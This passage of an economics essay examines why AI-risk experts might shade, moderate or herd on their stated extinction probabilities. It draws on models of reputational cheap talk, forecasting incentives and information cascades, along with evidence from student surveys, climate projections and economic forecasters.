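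Unlike the model, surveys have many respondents. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) reviews models in which honest reporting gets harder to sustain as a poll grows. An expert who will be consulted again may also want to seem impartial, which can offset her bias or even reverse it.

An expert whose probabilities nobody trusts may still be able to rank risks credibly. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. She doesn't care which one the buyer takes, as long as he buys. He won't believe her if she praises both, but he can believe her about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an expert who wants more money for AI safety, but doesn't mind how it is spent, can credibly say whether bioweapons or loss of control is the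 greater risk. But Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since a slight preference between the options could determine what the expert says. Most AI safety researchers work on one particular danger, so their rankings may be no more trustworthy than their probabilities.

Unlike the expert in the model, AI experts also give arguments and evidence that others can check. If a researcher claims that an AI model deceived its testers, a sceptic with access to that model can rerun the test. Economists have shown that when claims can be proved, the expert with the most alarming evidence will show it, so readers assume that anyone who stays silent has something less alarming. The expert with the next most alarming evidence then has a reason to show hers, and so on, until only the expert with the least alarming evidence has any reason to stay silent. This result holds only if readers know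 that the experts have evidence and are free to show it. Employees of AI companies often aren't free to describe unreleased models, so their silence reveals much less. Even when all the evidence is public, an expert still has to judge how much a model's deception in a test raises the probability of extinction, and legislators have to take that judgement on trust.

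## Why would an expert who wants more caution state a lower risk?

An expert who wants stricter rules has a reason to overstate the risk, and the models in the previous section mostly predict that she will. Yet some people who want much more caution about AI recommend the opposite. They think an expert who believes the risk is 30% will achieve more by saying 10%, because a legislator who hears 30% may decide she is a fanatic and stop listening. The basic model excludes this worry by assuming that the legislator already knows what the expert wants. If he doesn't know, he will use her estimate to judge her as well as the risk.

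### Being mistaken for a campaigner

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) begins with a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. So she may recommend a policy she believes is mistaken.

In Morris's model, an adviser receives a signal that is either high or low and sends a cheap-talk message about it. An impartial adviser wants the action the decision-maker would choose if he knew what she knows. A biased one always wants the highest possible action. The decision-maker can't tell which kind of adviser he has, and he will consult her again on a new question. The impartial adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her next time.

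Suppose a legislator who thinks high and low AI risk are equally likely asks an expert which it is. Half of all experts are campaigners who say "high" whatever the evidence. The other half are impartial, and their signals are right 80% of the time. If the impartial experts are honest, the legislator will hear "high" with a probability of 90% when the risk is high (from every campaigner and four-fifths of the impartial experts) and 60% when it is low. Hearing "high" should therefore multiply his odds of high risk by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. It would multiply them by 4 if he knew the expert was impartial, so the campaigners make "high" much weaker evidence. Hearing "low" should multiply his odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, just as it would if he knew the expert was impartial, because only impartial experts say "low".

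| How often impartial experts with a high signal say "high" | Effect of "high" on the odds | Effect of "low" on the odds | Legislator's probability after "high" and after "low" | Chance that an expert who says "high" is impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | × 1.5 | × 0.25 | 60% and 20% | 33% |
| Half the time | × 1.27 | × 0.67 | 56% and 40% | 20% |
| Never | × 1 | × 1 | 50% and 50% | 0% |

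Before the expert spoke, the legislator thought there was a 50% chance that she was impartial. If she honestly says "high", he lowers this to 33%, and if she says "low", he raises it to 100%. Even if everyone later learned that the risk was high, he would put the chance at only 44%, because campaigners say "high" in that situation more often than impartial experts do. Morris proves that saying "high" hurts an expert's reputation for impartiality, even when she is right, in every equilibrium in which the messages carry any information.

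Whether an impartial expert should hide a high signal depends on how much she cares about later decisions. Morris measures losses by the squared distance between the chosen policy and the best policy given the truth. On that measure, if the legislator expects impartial experts to be honest, she should be honest too unless the next decision matters at least 11 times as much as this one. But if he expects them to hide half of their high signals, she should hide hers once the next decision matters about three times as much, because reporting "high" then influences him less and damages her reputation more. An expert who cares five times as much about the next decision should therefore be honest if her colleagues are, but hide her high signal if they hide half of theirs.

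These figures assume that campaigners always say "high". In Morris's full model, campaigners also want to influence later decisions, so they sometimes say "low" to seem impartial. As impartial experts say "high" less often, saying it benefits campaigners less and identifies them more clearly, until they have no reason to say it either. Morris proves that if the impartial adviser cares enough about later decisions, the only equilibrium is one in which no one's statements convey any information, so she cannot distinguish herself from the campaigners.

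A survey of many such experts can still show whether the risk is high when impartial experts hide many of their high signals, provided that readers know what share they hide. If the impartial experts are honest, about 90% of respondents will say "high" when the risk is high and 60% when it is low. If they hide half of their high signals, the figures are 70% and 55%, which are still far enough apart to distinguish with a few hundred answers. But a reader who doesn't know what share they hide can't interpret a result of 60%. It could mean that the risk is low and the impartial experts are honest, or that the risk is high and they hide three-quarters of their high signals.

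### When suspicion does less harm

The pressure to say "low" arises because the legislator suspects bias in only one direction. If he is equally worried about lobbyists who always say "low", neither answer is more suspect, and an impartial expert can be honest. Morris warns that this result assumes only two possible signals. With a finer scale, he expects messages to cluster in the middle, because both ends look partisan.

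AI experts face suspicion from both sides, so one who wants to look impartial may state a middling number. That number depends on her audience. It might be 25% at a meeting of safety researchers, so an expert who believes the risk is 3% would have to overstate it there. Among machine-learning researchers in general, it might be 5% or 10%. Answers in the AI Impacts survey cluster at those numbers, which could reflect this behavior or honest rounding.

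If the adviser could later prove what signal she had seen, concern for her reputation would encourage honesty, but she can't prove an overall judgement such as a probability of extinction. A dislike of lying can still help, because it gives an expert a reason to say "high" even when nobody will believe her, so she stays honest even as her colleagues stop speaking up.

Readers would not necessarily be better off if they stopped judging experts by what they say, because campaigners who fear for their reputations exaggerate less, and readers who learn whom to trust make better decisions later. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest warnings, depending on how much each decision matters.

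### Who stops talking

Some experts leave the discussion instead of changing their number. A few years before Morris, the economist Glenn Loury described the general pattern in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), which treats political correctness as a convention that needs no censor. Members of a group use what people say to judge who shares the group's values. Those who share them mostly want to stay in good standing, so they avoid remarks that would raise doubts. The people who still make such remarks are then mostly those who don't share the values or don't care what the group thinks, so the listeners' suspicion is largely correct.

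Loury compares this to Gresham's law, which says that people hoard good coins and spend bad ones until only bad coins circulate. Moderates who fear being taken for zealots keep their opinions to themselves, and mostly zealots speak. An expert who puts the risk at 30% may keep quiet because she doesn't want to be grouped with people who think doom is certain. If many like her do the same, high estimates will come mainly from people who are certain, and a legislator will have even more reason to associate high estimates with them.

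Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, argues that speakers now address many audiences at once, and that the harshest audience determines the risk of speaking. An AI researcher who gives a journalist a number is also giving it to her employer, her colleagues and any legislator who reads the news. Loury also argues that when many people hold back, silence no longer indicates agreement, yet listeners still infer consensus from it. He offers no measurements, but his argument implies that the kind of distortion depends on how someone collects opinions. Extreme views will be overrepresented if experts choose whether to speak, as they do in newspapers. If an organiser gets nearly all of them to answer under their own names, they are more likely to cluster around the acceptable answer.

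### An experiment with students

Braghieri's experiment, mentioned earlier, shows how such crowding works. Braghieri surveyed 1,699 undergraduates at two Californian universities in three waves between 2019 and 2023. The students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Some statements were about sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and Confederate statues, and others were about less sensitive ones, such as import tariffs. Braghieri promised anonymity to a randomly chosen group. He told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and hinted that their names might be attached. In the last wave, the students in this second group saw their own full names on the screen.

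On the sensitive subjects, the public answers were closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus, by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. For individual statements, the shift was between a tenth and a third of a point. Answers on the less sensitive subjects barely changed. The average shift is only just statistically significant, and it is about half of what Braghieri found in the first wave alone.

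The public answers lost far more information than such a small shift suggests, even though readers who knew about the shift could easily correct for it. Braghieri tested how well the answers from the last wave predicted facts that he had recorded before the students knew whether their answers would be public. Given one Democrat and one student who was not a Democrat, a statistical model correctly identified the Democrat 82% of the time from their private answers, but only 75% of the time from their public answers. For picking out a student who had given money to a group that supports transgender athletes, the figures were 83% and 73%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that public statements were 30–50% less informative as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

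The likely reason is that students shaded their public answers by different amounts. Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, so a public 8 could come from someone who meant it or from someone whose private answer was 6. Braghieri calls this "scrambling", to distinguish it from pooling. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, information is lost because people respond differently to the same pressure. In the first wave, the gap in opinion between liberals and other students was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so a reader of the public answers would have overestimated how much the students agreed.

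Other students were poor at allowing for this. Orlando reports that they tended to take their peers' public answers at face value unless something drew their attention to social pressure. In the last version of the experiment, students tended to overestimate how far their peers had shaded. An earlier group, whom Braghieri had first shown two examples of public answers alongside the private average, did not overestimate it. Braghieri also found in the first round that most students did not recognise that political leaning was the main factor in who shaded. A plurality wrongly thought that white and male students had shaded more than others. Readers of AI risk estimates could make the same kind of mistake, for example by correcting company employees' estimates when academics were the ones holding back.

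If AI experts, like the students, differ in how much they care about their image, a lot of information could be lost even when their public and anonymous estimates differ little on average. The comparison is limited because the students gave opinions about campus controversies rather than probabilities, and they had less at stake than professional advisers do.

### Climate science and "least drama"

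Climate scientists, like AI experts, warn the public about a danger while critics call them alarmists. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed studies comparing earlier projections, especially those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with later observations. They concluded that scientists had underestimated important changes more often than overestimated them. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested it came from scientific norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation, which make dramatic claims look unscientific.

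One of their cases is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists did not yet understand it well enough to model it. The omission made the projection less alarming than many scientists thought the evidence warranted.

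This is evidence of caution, but only weak evidence of shading. The IPCC stated what it had left out, so a careful reader could allow for it. A scientist who demands more proof for dramatic claims than for dull ones may also form a lower estimate and report it honestly. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have overestimated some changes, and a different choice of cases might have produced a different balance of overestimates and underestimates. The IPCC also has to agree on its wording, which may favour cautious statements even if no individual author holds back.

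Even if the scientists hoped that restraint would protect their credibility, their opponents still accused them of alarmism. Bolder projections might have provoked even more distrust. The scientists also had an advantage that AI experts lack, because tide gauge and satellite measurements eventually show whether a sea level projection was too low.

### Does moderation work?

An expert might accept that moderating her estimate makes public debate less informative and still think she should do it. If officials come to regard her as a crank, she will lose her access to them and the chance to influence many smaller decisions. Suppose she believes the risk is 30%, a legislator believes it is 1%, and he will adopt her number if he takes her seriously and keep his own if he doesn't. If he would take 30% seriously one time in five, but 10% four times in five, saying 30% will bring his estimate to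 6.8% on average and saying 10% will bring it to 8.2%. Stating the lower risk therefore makes him more cautious on average, and it makes her more likely to be invited back.

However, the result is sensitive to how often he would take 30% seriously. At one time in four, the two numbers would work about equally well, and above that honesty would work better. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that officials respond better to blunt warnings than cautious experts expect. His evidence is mainly anecdotes like the dinner described earlier, and officials who agree to meet him may be unusually receptive. But the moderates' estimates of how officials would react may be no better founded, since people who never say 30% don't see how officials respond to it.

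Soares also argues that listeners notice when people hold back, because arguments about dangers that the speaker considers secondary never quite make sense. His argument is more persuasive about experts who talk about a different danger than about experts who understate a probability, since "10%" doesn't sound insincere by itself. But if an expert says the risk is 2% and demands a worldwide halt to AI development, the mismatch will make people wonder what she really believes.

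His more serious objection is that moderation produces the wrong policies. He says acquaintances of his have spent years warning officials about AI-assisted bioterrorism without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. Stating a low risk can fail in the same way. Suppose the legislator would support a halt only if he thought the risk was above 20%. Saying 30% gives the expert a one in five chance of getting a halt, and saying 10% gives her none, even though 10% raises his estimate more on average. Moderation therefore suits an expert who wants many small precautions better than one who wants a single drastic measure.

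Some people who worry about credibility suggest that experts describe the range of expert opinion instead of giving their own estimates. An expert can truthfully tell a legislator that some of her colleagues say 1% and others say 90%, and that nobody knows who is right. This may alarm him enough, and it doesn't ask him to trust one person's theory. It isn't shading as long as she makes clear that she is describing other people's views. But if she is almost certain of disaster, saying only that experts disagree will make her seem much less worried than she is. The range also depends on experts stating their own estimates, so it will be misleading if the most worried or least worried experts are unwilling to do so.

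All these tactics work best when few experts use them and readers don't expect them. Suppose 40 experts believe the risk is 10% and 20 believe it is 30%. If two of the worried experts say 10%, the average belief among those reporting 10% is about 11%. If all 20 do, it is about 17%. All 60 experts would then give the same answer, so a reader would need another source to know that 20 of them were worried. A reader who knew this would interpret "10%" as 17%. Saying 10% would then no longer make an expert seem moderate, and those who really believed 10% would seem more worried than they were. A reader who took the reports at face value would underestimate the experts' average belief.

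In Morris's model, as in the model in the previous section, the average policy in equilibrium is the same as if all the experts were honest. In the example with campaigners, the legislator's probability averages 50% in every row of the table. Moderation can therefore make policy more cautious on average only if legislators misjudge how common it is, and they are less likely to misjudge this when experts openly recommend moderation to one another.

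An expert has much less reason to understate the risk in an anonymous survey, where a high answer wouldn't threaten her access to officials. She might still worry that a high median would make her whole field look hysterical, but she has little to gain by lowering her own answer unless she expects many others to do the same.

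## How does wanting to look accurate change a forecast?

An expert who has no policy to promote may still shade her forecast because she wants people to think she is good at forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed that this wish often leads forecasters to report something other than their best estimate. They developed one theory for forecasters who want to seem well informed and another for forecasters who compete to come closest to the actual outcome, and the two motives distort forecasts in opposite directions.

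### Wanting to seem well informed

Suppose everyone expects a company's sales to grow by 5% next year, but an analyst has private evidence that points to 15%. The accepted forecast and her evidence each have a typical error of 5 percentage points, so she weights them equally and expects 10%. Her clients will eventually learn the actual growth and judge the quality of her evidence by how close it came. They can't see the evidence, but if they think she is honest, they can infer from her forecast of 10% that it pointed to 15%, because an honest forecast lies halfway between 5% and her evidence.

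The analyst expects growth of 10%, so she expects her evidence of 15% to look five points too high. She would rather her clients believed that her evidence was 10%. An honest analyst with that evidence would forecast 7.5%, so she does too. This is closer to the accepted forecast of 5% than her real expectation is, even though nobody rewards her for agreeing with accepted opinion. In general, if an honest forecast gives the evidence a weight of *w* and the accepted forecast a weight of 1 − *w*, the forecast that makes the analyst look most accurate gives the evidence a weight of *w*². Here *w* is 1/2, so her forecast is ¼ × 15 + ¾ × 5 = 7.5.

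Clients can't undo this shading by correcting for it. If they learned to read 7.5% as evidence of 15%, she would forecast 6.25% to make them infer 10%, and if they adjusted again, she would go lower still. As in Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice, only vague reports can be an equilibrium. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe one in which the forecaster reveals only whether her evidence is above or below the accepted forecast. In the example, clients would take "above" to mean 7.8% and "below" to mean 2.2%, and both would be right on average. Her reports would no longer be biased towards accepted opinion, but they would remove only 32% of the clients' uncertainty about sales, compared with 50% if she gave her honest forecast.

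The problem arises because the clients try to infer the evidence behind the forecast. If they committed in advance to judging her only by how far her forecast was from actual growth, her best forecast would be 10%. She could also be honest if there were no accepted forecast, because her belief would then be the same as her evidence.

These results assume that the forecaster doesn't know how good her evidence is. If she does know, she may exaggerate instead. Better evidence justifies moving further from accepted opinion, so a bold forecast can suggest that her evidence is good.

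### Unlikely events

The wish to seem well informed distorts forecasts most when accepted opinion strongly favours one answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) includes a case with two possible outcomes, which can be applied to AI. Suppose the accepted probability of a catastrophe is 5%, and an expert's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. Alarming evidence raises her estimate to 17%, and reassuring evidence lowers it to 1.3%. Her readers will later see whether the catastrophe happened and think better of her if her evidence pointed the right way.

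Even after seeing alarming evidence, the expert thinks there is an 83% chance that nothing will happen. She therefore expects to look better if readers believe her evidence was reassuring, so she reports 1.3% instead of 17%, lowering her forecast by 2.8 in log-odds. Readers who understand her motive learn nothing from the report, because she would say 1.3% whichever evidence she saw. With evidence as accurate as hers, she can be honest in equilibrium only if the accepted probability is between 20% and 80%. If the accepted probability is 5%, her evidence would have to be right at least 95% of the time for her to be honest.

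In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested this prediction in a laboratory with 94 participants. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core, and was drawn from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the two colours were unrelated. A reporter saw the shell and reported a colour. An evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher. Reporters could call an orange shell blue but could not call a blue shell orange.

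When 60% of the cores were blue, the chance of a blue core after seeing an orange shell was 33%, so honesty could be an equilibrium. When 80% were blue, the chance was 57% even after an orange shell, and a reporter did better by saying "blue". After some practice, reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but both figures are far from what a simple reading of the theory suggests. Many reporters lied where honesty could have been an equilibrium, and about 30% were mostly honest in both cases, perhaps because they disliked lying.

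The evaluators' behaviour contradicted the theory more clearly. Where reporters lied more, evaluators cared more about whether a report matched the core. They should have cared less, because a report of "blue" reveals less about the shell when reporters lie more. When 80% of the cores were blue and a "blue" report turned out wrong, evaluators put the chance of the informative urn at 30% on average. Given how reporters actually behaved, 44% would have been correct. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook inaccurate reports for dishonest ones. The evaluators' mistake made lying less profitable, though not enough to make most reporters honest.

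Another experiment replaced the evaluators with a computer program that trusted every report. The share of honest plans rose to about two-thirds when 60% of the cores were blue, but did not increase when 80% were. If AI experts behave similarly, trusting them more will encourage honesty only on questions where the accepted view is uncertain enough.

### Competing to be closest

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second theory, many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest and is split among those who tie. Honest forecasts would cluster around the accepted 5%, because everyone gives it some weight. If the analyst moves her forecast slightly above 10%, she barely reduces her chance of being right, but she shares the prize with noticeably fewer people if she wins.

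If all her rivals were honest, her best forecast would be 15%, which gives the accepted forecast no weight. But her rivals also have an incentive to exaggerate, and as their forecasts spread out, she gains less from exaggerating that much. In equilibrium, everyone gives their own evidence a weight of 0.62 instead of the honest weight of 0.5, and she forecasts 11.2%. A reader who knows the rules of the contest can work back from 11.2% to her evidence, so the exaggeration hides no information from them. A reader who takes the forecast at face value will think she is more optimistic about sales than she is.

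Competition for publicity can lead forecasters who agree completely to publish different forecasts. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, models forecasters who have identical information and whose employers value the publicity that goes to the most accurate one. Suppose 100 forecasters all think economic growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, and a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%. If they all forecast 2%, each has a 60% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 20% chance of getting all of it. If publicity is all that matters, 60 will end up forecasting 2%, 20 will forecast 1% and 20 will forecast 3%. When employers also reward accuracy, the forecasts cluster more tightly.

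### Why the spread of forecasts reveals so little

The spread of forecasts depends partly on how good the forecasters' evidence is, so the spread alone doesn't show whether they are conforming or thinking independently. Honest forecasters cluster when their evidence is poor, because they stay close to accepted opinion, and also when it is excellent, because they all come close to the truth. The table uses Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas to show the standard deviation of the forecasts, in percentage points, if the accepted sales forecast has a typical error of 5 points. In the third column, forecasters shade their forecasts to impress readers who think they are honest.

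| Typical error of each forecaster's own evidence | Honest | Shading to seem well informed | Competing to be closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 1.25 | 0.08 | 4.38 |
| 5 points | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.09 |
| 1.3 points | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

A spread of 1.25 points could come from honest forecasters with poor evidence, honest forecasters with excellent evidence, forecasters who shade their forecasts heavily, or forecasters who exaggerate. An observer can't tell these groups apart without knowing how good their evidence is. Forecasters may also disagree because they started from different views, a possibility these models leave out.

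Past outcomes can help show whether forecasters shade or exaggerate. When an analyst has shaded her forecast from 10% to 7.5%, growth will average 10%, which is further from accepted opinion than her forecast, whereas if she has exaggerated to 11.2%, growth will average less than she forecast. An economist with many forecasts and outcomes can look for these patterns, although this test would miss forecasters who say only "above" or "below", because they are right on average. Nobody can use the test on forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

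### What economic forecasters do

Economic forecasters have long records that researchers can check, and most of the evidence suggests that they exaggerate. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two theories in one model and fitted it to 1,318 forecasts of annual American economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when honest forecasters would have given it 0.13. In their model, competition therefore mattered much more than the wish to seem well informed. But forecasters who honestly overrated their information would have produced the same pattern. The estimate also assumes that all forecasters started from the same view, and it may be too high if they didn't.

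Comparing forecasters with different incentives gives better evidence of strategy. Laster and colleagues compared 1,197 growth forecasts from 129 firms, published between 1976 and 1995 in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for planning, to value accuracy most, and independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, to value publicity most. On average, independent forecasters differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points and industrial corporations by 0.37. The type of firm explained about 10% of the variation in these distances, so real disagreement could explain much of the rest. Bold people may also be more likely to become independent forecasters, in which case the difference would partly reflect personality rather than incentives.

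Boldness seems to have made the independents less accurate. Of the 38 firms with long enough records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. A firm that cared only about accuracy could have copied the consensus.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that forecasters become bolder and less accurate as they get older and more established. He studied *Business Week* forecasts by 118 economists and 15 economic models from 1971 to 1992. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus with each ten years of experience. Age was probably not the cause, because forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while the 11 who founded firms under their own names became much bolder. Lamont argues that owners want publicity more than employees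 do, and that a good forecast helps a reputation more than a bad one harms it.

If AI experts respond to publicity in the same way, those who run their own organisations or sell books may give more extreme estimates than colleagues with similar beliefs. But people with extreme beliefs about AI have more reason to found organisations and write books, so a comparison like Laster's would be harder to interpret.

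### Anonymous forecasts

Comparing named forecasts with anonymous ones gives ambiguous evidence about the effect of reputation. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies its participants, about 40 each quarter, only by code numbers. Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were even more spread out than those in a survey that named its forecasters, and suggested that anonymous forecasters might exaggerate more. The wider spread could equally mean that anonymity freed people from pressure to conform, or that the two surveys attracted different people.

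Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested Lamont's finding on the anonymous survey and got results that contradicted it. The conflict could mean that being named makes experienced forecasters bolder, or, as Stark argued, it could come from a difference in the surveys' methods.

A simpler reason why anonymity may not change much is that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, according to industry experts whom Marinovic and colleagues cite. Preparing a second forecast takes effort, and some forecasters may worry that the survey's organisers would notice if the two differed. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, also conclude that participants reuse their public forecasts, so the incentives they face in public affect their anonymous answers too.

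Gemmi and Valchev therefore compared the Philadelphia survey with forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff make for internal use, which the public sees only five years later. Participants in the survey gave too little weight to information that all of them had, such as the average forecast from the previous survey, and too much to everything else. This is what one would expect from people who want to stand out. The Federal Reserve's forecasts showed no such pattern, although its staff may differ from private forecasters in more than their incentives.

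Gemmi and Valchev use a model fitted to these data to estimate that participants' true beliefs were 20–80% less spread out than their forecasts. They also estimate that exaggeration made the average forecast 30–100% more precise than the average of the true beliefs. Misreporting can improve the average in this way because forecasters who overweight their private information put more of it into the average, where their individual errors largely cancel.

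Other economists dispute the evidence for strategy. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas find that participants in the same survey overreact to both public and private information, and consider overconfidence as an alternative explanation. Gemmi and Valchev reply that the analysis has to isolate the part of public information that came as a surprise, and that forecasters underreact to that part.

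AI experts who have often stated a probability of doom in interviews may repeat it even in an anonymous survey. Most of the thousands of researchers AI Impacts surveyed probably had no public estimate to repeat, so anonymity may do more to encourage honest answers from them than from well-known experts.

### When nobody will see the outcome

Both of Ottaviani and Sørensen's theories assume that people learn the outcome in time to judge the forecaster, which they probably won't if she estimates the risk of extinction by 2100. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody ever observed the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat the accepted forecast. Poor evidence is more likely than good evidence to be far from the truth, but readers who will never know the truth can only compare the evidence with accepted opinion. If the accepted forecast is 5%, evidence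 pointing to 15% looks more like an error than evidence pointing to 5%. The sales analyst would then forecast 5% whatever her evidence, and readers would learn nothing from her.

A small chance that the clients will learn the outcome helps only a little. Suppose they have a one in ten chance of learning the actual growth, and will otherwise compare her evidence with the accepted 5%. If they penalise her by the squared distance, she will want them to infer that her evidence pointed to 5.5%, so she will forecast 5.25%.

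Readers might instead judge an expert by how well she agrees with other experts. This can also destroy the information in the forecasts, even though the other experts have evidence too. The analyst expects growth of 10%, so she expects her colleagues' evidence to average 10% and their honest forecasts to average 7.5%. If she wants to match them, she will forecast 7.5%. But if they all reason this way, she should expect their average to be 6.25% and forecast that instead. Repeating the reasoning lowers her forecast to about 5.6%, and eventually everyone forecasts 5%. This happens even if nobody sees anyone else's forecast first. The next section discusses experts who answer in sequence, who can also copy one another.

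Conforming to different audiences can also make experts' reports differ more than their beliefs do. Suppose two experts both believe that the risk from AI is 10%, and each shifts her report halfway towards her audience's view in log-odds. If one audience accepts 5% and the other 25%, they will report 7% and 16%. Surveys of machine-learning researchers and of safety researchers could exaggerate the disagreement between the two groups in this way.

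Some experts won't conform even when nobody can check their forecasts. An expert who seems to know how good her own evidence is may impress people with a bold number, and without an outcome, nothing will expose her if she is wrong. Laster and colleagues also mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists keep calling forecasters with extreme views whether or not those views prove correct. An expert who says 99% or 0.01% may get more invitations than one who says 10%. If experts instead competed to be proved right, one who cared only about winning would give the lowest number she could, because nobody can collect a prize after extinction.

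Accepted opinion on AI risk is weak, which is an advantage over the sales example. The surveys described earlier differ widely, so an expert has no consensus to shade her forecast towards. She may have more reason to shade it if journalists and officials come to treat one figure, such as 5%, as the view of the whole field.

Experts can also earn a reputation from questions that are answered sooner, such as how well AI systems will perform on a benchmark next year. Readers can then judge them on more than agreement with accepted opinion, but this won't necessarily make experts honest about extinction risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the same distortions arise when readers judge a forecaster on several outcomes. An expert with an excellent record on benchmarks could still distort her estimate of extinction risk, because the benchmark results wouldn't reveal it.

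## What happens when experts defer to one another's numbers?

Most AI experts have seen earlier survey results and heard colleagues' numbers before anyone asks for theirs, whereas the forecasters in the previous section's models all answered at once. Suppose an expert's own evidence points to a risk of 20%, but everyone who spoke before her said 5%. She might say 5% because so many colleagues have convinced her that her evidence is misleading, which economists call an *information cascade*. She might say it because being wrong alone would damage her reputation more than being wrong with others, which is *reputational herding*. Or she might be sure that the risk is 20% but say 5% until enough other people speak up, which is *preference falsification*. Each case adds another estimate of 5% to the aggregate, but an expert in a cascade isn't shading her estimate, because she believes it.

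### How a cascade discards evidence

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. They all know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All 100 end up in A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

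In the same year, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently described the same process. Its model can be applied to AI experts who say in turn whether the risk is high or low. Suppose high and low risk are equally likely at the outset, each expert's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and an expert who finds the case evenly balanced follows her own evidence. The first two experts have alarming evidence, and the next six have reassuring evidence.

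| Expert | Her own evidence | Her belief that the risk is high | What she says | Belief that all the evidence so far would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 70% | "High" | 70% |
| 2 | High | 84% | "High" | 84% |
| 3 | Low | 70% | "High" | 70% |
| 4 | Low | 70% | "High" | 50% |
| 5 | Low | 70% | "High" | 30% |
| 6 | Low | 70% | "High" | 16% |
| 7 | Low | 70% | "High" | 7% |
| 8 | Low | 70% | "High" | 3% |

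The third expert has one reassuring piece of evidence against two alarming ones, so she rightly says "high". The fourth knows that the third would have said "high" whatever her own evidence was, so she too has only the first two experts' evidence to weigh against her own. The same is true of every later expert, so from the third onwards, no one's answer tells the others anything about her evidence. A survey of these eight experts would find that they all think the risk is probably high, when their combined evidence supports only a 3% probability that it is. Making the survey anonymous wouldn't help, because they are already reporting what they believe.

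In this example, a long line of experts settles on the wrong answer 16% of the time. If an expert with balanced evidence tosses a coin instead, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume, the figure is 25%. A majority vote among 100 experts who had not heard one another's answers would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

AI experts usually give probabilities, which can prevent a cascade. If the third expert said "70%", her colleagues could tell that her evidence was reassuring, since with alarming evidence she would have said 93%. Exact reports would follow the last column of the table down to 3%. But experts tend to round their answers, as the clusters at 5% and 10% in the AI Impacts survey suggest, and this can bring the cascade back. Suppose the accepted figure is 5% and each expert has weak evidence that raises or lowers the odds by a factor of 1.3. An expert with alarming evidence arrives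 at 6.4% and rounds it to 5%, so the next expert can't tell that she had any. If six experts in a row have alarming evidence, they will all say 5%, although their combined evidence supports 20%.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. The eighth expert in the table has heard seven people say "high", but has learned only what the first two knew. If someone published one reassuring result, no more reliable than each expert's own evidence, the next expert with reassuring evidence would find the evidence evenly balanced and say "low". Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that people enforce through punishment, which small shocks rarely break.

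Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know the order in which they'll choose may all prefer a rule that stops the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Collecting survey answers privately has a similar effect, but respondents may still remember the last survey's results.

### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) argued that managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations. In their model, some managers are able and others are guessing, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. The able managers' information leads them to make similar mistakes.

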